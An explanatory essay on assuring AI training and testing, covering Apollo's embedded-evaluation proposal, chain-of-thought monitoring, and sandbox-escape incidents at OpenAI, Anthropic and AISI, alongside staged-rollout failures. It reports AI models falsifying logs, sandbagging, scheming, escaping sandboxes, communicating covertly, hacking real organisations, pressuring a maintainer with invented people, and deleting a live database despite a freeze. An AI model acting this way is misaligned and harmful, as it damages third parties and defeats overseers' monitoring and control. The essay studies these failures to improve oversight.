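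Anthropic also believes that, at current capability levels, the most worrying kinds of misalignment would leave detectable signs in training data. It says other kinds might not, but expects them to be less severe because they are unlikely to amount to a consistent strategy. One example is habits from pre-training that later training fails to correct, which Anthropic considers the root cause of the blackmail seen in tests of Claude models.

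### Would they fade by the end?

The author gives several reasons the signs might fade. A model that has practised a line of reasoning may need to write less of it down, and training often favours shorter reasoning. Safety training can change how a model phrases its thoughts. Developers who find alarming reasoning may also train the model on calmer examples.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a checkpoint from late in o3's RL with the released model. The results differed from one test scenario to another:

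| Scenario | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| The model may falsify a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| The model may claim to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| The model may score badly on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the log scenario, the warning signs had faded by release, so someone who tested only the released model would have found little to worry about. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had just stopped writing down worrying thoughts. The signs persisted or grew in the other two scenarios, so they do not always fade.

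The author also notes that, in Apollo's tests of covert behaviour, GPT-5.6 mentioned that it was being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did, and suspects that it recognised the tests so easily that it didn't need to mention them. This evidence is weaker because it compares two products rather than two checkpoints from one run, and the newer model may have thought about tests less.

The tendency to scheme found in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 was still visible in the finished model. Apollo Research had tested only the snapshot when Anthropic released the model, and later ran the tests on the released version. When the prompt gave the model no goal, the released version schemed half as often as the snapshot, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the prompt pushed a goal strongly, the rate did not change significantly.

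OpenAI says models' reasoning is generally interpretable and easy to monitor for now, but warns that this may not last. As long as the reasoning stays that way, tests of the final model should catch more problems than the proposal suggests.

### Three levels of access

Apollo wants outside assessors to start with the least sensitive material and work up to more sensitive material. At the first level, they test checkpoints without seeing any training data. They look for reasoning about how to satisfy the training process, attempts to gain power, and long-term goals. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, which Apollo thinks companies could start doing immediately. Letting the assessors question the checkpoints directly would be more useful, because they could follow up on anything odd.

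The chance of catching the signs depends on how many checkpoints are tested. If the signs are visible for only 5% of a run, at an unknown point, testing four evenly spaced checkpoints would have a 20% chance of landing in that period. It would take about 20 checkpoints to be sure of landing in it, and the tests would still have to be able to detect the signs.

The next level is the training data, which includes fine-tuning examples, RL tasks and their reward code, and records of what the model did in those tasks. If a checkpoint behaves deceptively in a test, only the training records can show whether it also did so in training and earned reward for it, which would be much more serious. The records can also help show whether the behaviour came from one faulty dataset or from a pressure common to hundreds of tasks. The longer version of the proposal adds that inspectors of the training data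 might find a loyalty that someone had deliberately trained into a model, whereas testers of the final version might have to guess what triggers it.

To limit what a developer has to share, Apollo suggests picking two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and inspecting only the data used between them. This would work well if a single bad dataset caused the change, but the data between two checkpoints may look no different from what came before. In Schreiber and Goldstein's first DeepSeek run, the model deteriorated sharply after step 8 even though it was still training on the same kind of insecure code.

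At the third level, assessors review the developer's decisions. The developer keeps a log of what it noticed at each point, such as a failed test or strange reasoning, and how it responded, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint, adding a dataset or repairing a task. Apollo expects companies to find such a log easier to share than training data. OpenAI has set a partial precedent by having outside experts review its methods and evidence when they could not practically run the experiments themselves.

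### Training on the model's reasoning by accident

Developers usually try not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought. If training favours innocent-looking reasoning, the reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

Anthropic broke this rule by mistake. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes, according to Anthropic, a technical error gave the code that calculates the reward access to the model's reasoning. The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is unsure how much the error changed the final model, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing its work.

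Testing the finished Mythos Preview could not by itself have revealed this history, but the history changes how the test results should be interpreted. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of good intentions if the model might have been rewarded for producing it. This is loosely similar to how the order of construction locks stresses into a beam, though Anthropic and Apollo do not make that comparison.

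Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading 100 randomly chosen inputs to the reward code would probably have exposed the error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. But Opus 4.6 had another error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Reading 100 random samples would find that error at most 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require reading at least 30,000.

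A more direct check is to alter the reasoning in a transcript, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the reward changes. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, also doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. It suspects that ordinary training has a larger effect, because Claude models don't separate their reasoning sharply from their answers, so training on the answers also changes the reasoning.

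Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the leak to several misconfigurations. In April, the company froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system that runs them, and added protections against a repeat.

### How repeated corrections can hide a fault

A developer that finds a fault during training can remove the cause or train against the symptom. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks that taught them. It could instead have kept the faulty checkpoint and trained it on good examples until tests no longer showed the problem.

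Each correction of the second kind may be reasonable. But the developer keeps trying corrections until the test result improves, so over many rounds this process selects for models that pass the test. Apollo Research describes this loop as an optimisation process in addition to the training algorithm.

The number of attempts it took to fix a fault affects how far a clean test result can be trusted. In a hypothetical case, 90% of faults are easy to fix. Each attempt on an easy fault has a 90% chance of curing it, a 1% chance of hiding it from the test and a 9% chance of leaving it visible. For the other 10%, which are stubborn, those chances are 5%, 5% and 90%. If the test first comes back clean after one attempt, the chance that the fault is still there is 1.7%. If it first comes back clean after three, the chance is 28%, because a fault that was still visible after two attempts is probably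 a stubborn one. The final test result is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs the log of attempts to distinguish them.

Even a single correction can be hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 against covert behaviour and cut its rate from about 13% to 0.4%. The models often recognised that they were being tested, which also reduced the behaviour, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

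Anthropic tries to limit the problem by keeping its main checks separate from training. When its monitoring or audits find a fault, it builds a small test that reproduces the fault, uses the test to compare fixes, and draws the training examples from elsewhere. For example, Anthropic recently had to correct excessive refusals of requests about AI safety research. It found that certain features of writing style were triggering the refusals and rebalanced the datasets responsible, without training on any safety research requests. This is much better than training on the test, but the company acknowledges that its checks still influence training indirectly, so an outside reviewer would want to know how often that had happened.

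### Objections to the proposal

From conversations with their staff, the author has the impression that developers trace almost every known fault to a specific cause, such as a bad dataset or a broken reward. If they are right, developers can find and repair faults without outside help. The dataset missing from Opus 4 fits this view, and so does an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 real RL tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the model before this training did not misbehave as much.

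But a fault can go unrepaired even when it has a specific cause. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its RL tasks for problems. In some cases, its reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. Apollo worries that busy teams have an incentive to settle on whichever explanation offers the easiest fix. The objection therefore supports inspecting data more than it counts against it, although it doesn't settle whether the inspectors need to come from outside.

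Trade secrets are a more practical obstacle. Some material, such as millions of transcripts, is valuable only in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. But a new training method may fit in a few sentences, which an assessor will remember after reading them. Apollo Research relies on confidentiality agreements for this, and notes that financial auditors and chip manufacturers already handle their clients' secrets. It also suggests developing the assessment methods on old training runs, which would be less useful to a competitor.

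Nobody has a validated test for scheming. Assessors need access to develop one, but developers are reluctant to grant it until a test exists. Anthropic has shown how to validate a narrower check by running part of its training monitor on known examples. That part caught about 90% of the reward hacks and all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Doing the same for scheming would require realistic examples of scheming models, but Anthropic found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. Few organisations can do this work, and it has no agreed technical standards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, noted the same problems with outside assessment generally.

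Better interpretability could make this method unnecessary. If researchers could reliably identify a model's aims from its internal workings, they would only need to examine the final version. The author accepts this, but wants to look for signs during training until interpretability is that reliable.

Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in their adoption. It argues that they need not delay a release because they can run alongside training. That is true of collecting the evidence, but a serious finding should pause training until someone has dealt with it.

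### The first attempt at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research and three other organisations. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. One of their questions was whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the systems meant to align or control them.

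The two sides soon disagreed about access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that access under the pilot appeared much more restricted than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

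If Meinke is right, Apollo could still find a faulty reward in the part of the training run it sees. But it could not confirm that training never gave the model an incentive for subversion, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says every developer should be able to claim. The incentive could have come from another part of the run, and later training could have hidden its effects before the assessors arrived.

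## Models run without their full safeguards and monitors

Assessors examine training runs for problems that may surface later, but a model can also cause harm while it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI switched off some safeguards for a routine test of what its models could do, believing that the models could not reach the internet. They found a way to reach it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had also disclosed incidents.

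### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about the dates and decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The model mainly responsible was a research model that only a few staff used and that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with difficult work and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model of similar scale, played a smaller part.

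OpenAI ran both models in sandboxes. For many tasks, it blocked internet access and intended each agent to work alone. But agents sometimes had to install software, so they could all reach an internal service that supplied it.

On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a file it could not get and left a note in that service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents had also got past the controls on internet access. An internal team noticed both problems around then, but the agents kept using the board through June.

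By late June, agents were also taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. On 26 June, some of them gained administrator access to the shared service. The next day, a security monitor flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to the test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The monitor worked, so the failure on 27 June was one of judgement. OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason for the advice. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert is easy to explain away. The engineers at Quebec and Miami also had a ready explanation for the damage they saw.

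Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had discovered, and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. The rebuild also wiped the message board, whose importance the leaders of the response did not yet understand. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

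OpenAI had repaired the environment, but it put back the same research model, which had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet were accessible. Wiping the board could not remove what the model had learned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

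The agents' first few attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed. One succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild went live. A new message board appeared later that day. In terms of D(t) ≤ R(t), OpenAI had strengthened R against one known method and left D unchanged. To check the condition before the restart, OpenAI would have had to determine whether the rebuilt service could withstand the model that had just defeated the old one.

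### The intrusion and how OpenAI found out

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

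The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some concluded that Hugging Face's systems held something useful. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

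Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about a separate attack by its agents on its own systems. The agents read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. That alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and it told the public a day later.

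It is hard to end an intermediate state completely. On 19 July, a different research model regained administrator access with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind. On 29 July, six days after staff had reported that every workload using the responsible family of models was shut down, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint from that family. A company cannot stop all the copies of a model unless it knows where they are. Building sites keep a register of their temporary works for the same reason, although OpenAI does not make this comparison.

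The independent investigation provides better evidence about the scale of the attack than about OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the events in training and the company's response. The investigators also had to use AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the late-May sighting, the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July. The account reflects badly on OpenAI, so there is little reason to think the company made it up, though it could have left things out.

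### What the missing protections would have done

The models in these tests ran without the system prompt, classifiers or automatic review of actions that protect OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks computer systems outside its task. Using the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) could reduce that rate more than 100-fold.

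This is a large effect for such ordinary measures, but the experiments are preliminary, and even a small rate matters when a company launches tens of thousands of agents. One per cent of the 700 attackers would be seven agents. The true number might have been lower, because many agents joined only after they found others on the board, and so few might never have found each other. But one agent might have been enough to get into Hugging Face.

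OpenAI also replayed the incident through its newer safeguards. The automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

These replays probably make the safeguards look more effective than they are. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors in its investigation better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI adds that its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but they would also have flagged the work OpenAI had asked the agents to do, so it could not have run the test with them switched on.

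An internal team had seen the board more than six weeks before the breach, and security staff had received an alert two weeks before it, so a lack of warning was not OpenAI's main problem. An extra page on 10 July would have prevented the attack only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

### Which work the monitors covered

OpenAI was already monitoring models' reasoning before the incident, but not everywhere. It had concentrated on frontier RL runs and on staff use of frontier models, because these combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. An isolated test seemed less dangerous. In August, OpenAI changed the requirements:

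| Work in which a model can use tools | Monitoring before the incident | Required from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RL training | Many frontier runs | All runs, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Evaluations | None on the tests in this incident | All evaluations, for the same models |
| Other use, such as coding by staff | A large majority of internal coding agents | All use of the forthcoming Astra model |

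Under its old policy, OpenAI relied on the sandbox to contain the agents, and because it had the sandbox, a monitor seemed less necessary. So when the agents got out, no monitor was watching them.

In the new system, inexpensive detectors check everything the model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

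Under this rule, staff need a sufficient reason to let a test continue, whereas the test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. If both steps took their full 30 minutes, the pause would come after an hour, well short of the 13 hours the agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's systems. But that hour starts only when the monitoring detects something, and "expected to pause" still leaves the decision to people. OpenAI says it is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

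Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation, though the figure varies a lot between workloads, so companies may be tempted to save money by checking only a sample of transcripts. Anthropic generally did this with its own evaluations, after they had finished. A company that reviews a random 10% of its transcripts has a 10% chance of seeing an incident that happened in a single run, and a 34% chance of seeing at least part of one that spread over four runs. Even if it sees the incident, it is too late to prevent the harm.

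OpenAI's threshold also leaves out weaker models, even though they can do a lot of damage if they already have a way to escape.

### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. All three involved test environments built by Irregular, an outside firm. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

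The models mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and did not need to escape from anything. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions.

In August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, and among them it found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other work and found nothing else as severe, according to a later assessment by Anthropic. The four incidents were:

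- **An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package. It was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.
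- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic considered these mainly operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It now believes the models were too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and were reckless in pursuing the task, a trait Anthropic had already seen in early versions of Mythos Preview. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued in reruns.

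Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so closing the connection deals with the immediate danger, but it doesn't change the models. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is better but would still be alarming on a real network.

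Irregular had a similar case with OpenAI's models, which broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company. A source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the sandbox had internet access to make the results realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on the arrangements. If so, whoever set up the test may have deliberately left out the barrier that Anthropic found missing, and each party could have checked its own part and found nothing wrong.

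### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through its safeguards. Its new monitors, which block actions in real time, reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that screen actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two.

A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards did worse. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The monitors in OpenAI's replay had an easier task because the agents wrote openly about cheating and about attacking a third party. A monitor that depends on a model's reasoning is much weaker when that reasoning contains a plausible excuse, whether or not the model "believes" it. Extra computation won't fix this unless the monitor also checks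 the claim against other evidence, such as network traffic.

Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had focused its monitoring on staff use of agents and too little on evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It built a modified version for reinforcement learning, because a model in training might otherwise learn to avoid the monitor instead of learning not to try to escape.

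Outside testers who use unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. They should confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and have the model look for weaknesses in it under close supervision. They should also make sure that the task can be solved, monitor each run as it happens, and tell the model what it must not do. For example, a prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet. The instruction still applies if the model gets internet access anyway, whereas a model that was told there is no internet has reason to think that whatever it finds is part of the exercise.

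The check before each evaluation resembles a permit to load for temporary works in construction, though Anthropic doesn't make this comparison. Someone has to inspect the actual sandbox on the day of the evaluation, because even a correctly designed sandbox may have a connection that somebody left open.

### Internet access on purpose

In AISI's incident, the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so no escape was involved. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the access was meant to let the agents download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. AISI also had the developers' cybersecurity classifiers switched off. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks.

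Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

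Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went wrong in this way, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These aren't reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Some prompts also contained a mistake that made the task seem impossible without breaking the limits, though agents broke them in some correctly configured runs as well.

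AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. OpenAI's public announcement, four days before the first of these actions, had given it a recent reason to reconsider. AISI had no monitor designed for the test. A general security system detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

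The three cases differ in how the models reached the internet and in how long it took anyone to notice:

| Tests | Internet access | What exposed the attacks | Time from the first known attack to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but the agents got past the controls | An alert about a different attack | Nine days |
| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | A search of old transcripts | Up to seven months |
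| AISI | Given on purpose | A general alert about network traffic | Up to three days |

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. This fits what happened at Anthropic and AISI well, but only partly explains what happened at OpenAI. Although nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning in OpenAI's tests, the network's security monitor worked and raised an alert, which did not stop them.

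### Why testers remove safeguards

A developer has to know what a model can do before deciding which protections it needs. If a classifier blocks every attempt to write an exploit during testing, the model will score close to zero however skilled it is. The developer could then give a highly capable model safeguards meant for a weak one. Someone who steals the weights or gets around the classifier could use the model's full ability, so the test should measure that ability.

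Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as good science, though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Anthropic is stricter, saying that removing the safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained.

But protections differ in how much they interfere with the measurement, so the argument for removing one does not automatically apply to the others. Testers have to remove a classifier that refuses hacking requests, because it would block the task. A monitor that only watches and alerts people has no direct effect on the score. A monitor that ends a run when the agent attacks a real company does affect the result, but by then the run was no longer measuring what it was meant to measure. A prompt that forbids attacks on outsiders may make the model somewhat more cautious in general, which is a real drawback, but testers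 could measure this effect by running part of the test with and without the prompt in a sealed environment.

On this reasoning, the July tests could have kept most of their protection, and they would probably have been better tests too. ExploitGym is meant to show whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but within hours many of the agents had obtained the answer some other way. They continued because they expected the grader to check their method. OpenAI's version did not check it, so cheating could have earned them a pass.

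Impossible tasks are a harder problem. Anthropic wants testers to confirm that each task has a solution, which would remove one of the main pressures to cheat. But it can be hard to prove that a software flaw is exploitable without exploiting it. If testers drop every task that no model has solved, they also lose the tasks that would reveal the next jump in ability. OpenAI is trying to train models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken. That would let it keep the hard tasks, provided the training works on models that have also learned to persist.

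A comparison with construction is useful here, although none of these organisations makes it. Removing the props at Skyline Plaza shifted their load to a slab that was too weak to carry it. Similarly, when testers switch off the system prompt, the classifiers and the review of actions, the sandbox has to contain behaviour that those protections would have prevented or stopped, and it may not be strong enough to do so alone. Testers therefore need to check that the remaining safeguards are strong enough for the model they are about to test, using that model.

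### Temporary tests in a permanent environment

Each test run lasted hours or days, and nobody planned to keep a model in that configuration, so it is natural to call it an intermediate state. The environments where the tests ran lasted longer. OpenAI's agents worked in the same kind of research environment in training and in testing, and agents in one run could find what others had left behind. Anthropic has run cybersecurity evaluations on successive models since February 2025.

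A developer that repeats a short, slightly risky test all year is exposed to the risk all year, so the brevity of each run makes the risk look smaller than it is. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 100,000 independent runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one harmful run. The real runs were not independent, since four of the six harmful runs were attempts at the same exercise, but the risk still accumulates as tests are repeated.

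OpenAI's research model fits the idea of an intermediate state even less well. It was not being prepared for release to customers, so there was no end state to check, and a pre-release review would never have covered it. OpenAI now says it will test alignment throughout a model's life, including in models it uses only internally or to train other models.

It makes more sense to treat the run as an intermediate state and the research environment as a permanent structure. The environment would be designed to contain the most capable model that anyone is allowed to put in it, with its safeguards off and plenty of time to work. A stronger model would then require a new check before it went in, which is the step AISI missed. This argument comes from engineering practice, but the companies have moved in the same direction. Anthropic says test environments increasingly need the same security as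 any other system in which its models run. OpenAI's new design assumes that any single machine or service could be compromised, and it puts two independent layers of network isolation around the riskiest work. In August, OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls.

A good initial design would not be enough. OpenAI had tested its old sandbox too, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. The environment also keeps changing after the test. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a gap.

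## Changing tools, permissions and software versions in stages

Companies rarely change a whole live system at once. They install new software on one machine after another, or change permissions in one part of a database at a time, so that customers can keep using the service and a fault affects only some of them at first. Until the change is complete, old and new parts must work together, often in combinations that nobody has tested. Four companies have had live systems fail partway through such a change, and database and network engineers have developed ways to make the steps safe.

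### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was an American brokerage. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS handled at least 1% of trading in listed US shares. In July 2012 Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

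From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had any way to stop. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million and, according to NYU, later agreed to pay another $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

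The old system had been safe because no order carried the flag, and the finished upgrade would have been safe because Power Peg would have been gone from every server. More testing of the new code would not have revealed the problem, since the code worked wherever Knight had installed it. Finding the problem required comparing the eight servers. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. Acting on the 97 automated emails that mentioned Power Peg in the hour and a half before the market opened could also have prevented it, but staff did not generally read messages of that type.

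While trying to stop the trading, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders were still arriving with the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. This combination of old software and new orders was worse than the mixture Knight was trying to fix.

### Cloudflare's alternating files

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks and bots. Every five minutes, a database query listed the traits that its bot-detection model looks for, and Cloudflare sent the list to every machine in its network. Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage on 18 November to a gradual change to permissions across the database cluster, which engineers began at 11:05 UTC. On servers with the new permissions, the query could see a second set of tables and returned duplicate entries. The duplicates pushed the list from its usual 60 or so traits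 to more than 200, the most that the software using it could hold, and the software crashed.

Each list was good or bad depending on which database server ran the query. The network failed, recovered and failed again, so engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page happened to go down at the same time, which made an attack seem likelier. If half the cluster had changed, the next list would have had an even chance of being good whatever the engineers did, so a useless fix could easily have seemed to work.

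Once every database server had the new permissions, every list was bad and the failure became constant. A test of the finished configuration would have exposed the fault if it included the query and the software that used the results. Testing the permissions alone would have missed it, because they worked as intended. Cloudflare's case is therefore weaker evidence than Knight's for checking intermediate states, though the mixed cluster made the fault harder to diagnose.

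Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare gave no cost estimate for the outage but called it the company's worst since 2019.

### Claude requests on the wrong servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing some servers to run Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and a token is a word or part of one. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that from 5 August about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misdirected more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

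The fault affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. A conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so one user could get several poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect this fault, which was in the routing between two groups of servers. They were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A test sent straight to either group would also have bypassed the routing. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use.

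Two more bugs, with different symptoms, appeared on 25 and 26 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) points out that Claude runs on three kinds of hardware, so engineers have to validate any infrastructure change on all of them. One of the bugs appeared when Anthropic removed a workaround it had added in December 2024 for a fault that sometimes dropped the most likely next token. Its engineers believed they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. Evidence that the system could run correctly without the workaround would have been useful before they removed it.

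Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates the Sonnet 4 routing bug from 5 August to 4 September, and the fix reached the last platforms on 18 September. Anthropic published no estimate of the harm to users, which was mainly bad answers and wasted time.

### Replit's shared database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and changes apps on request. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

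The project had moved from development into use, but the database setup and the agent's permissions had not changed. Until then, apps on Replit had used one database for both development and live data, according to a Replit blog post quoted by PulseAugur. An agent with permission to change test data could therefore delete real records too. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access needed to violate it.

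The danger came from letting the agent use development permissions on live data. Testing it on disposable data would not have revealed much, because a deletion there does little harm. Testing it with separate databases would have shown that it could not reach the live data.

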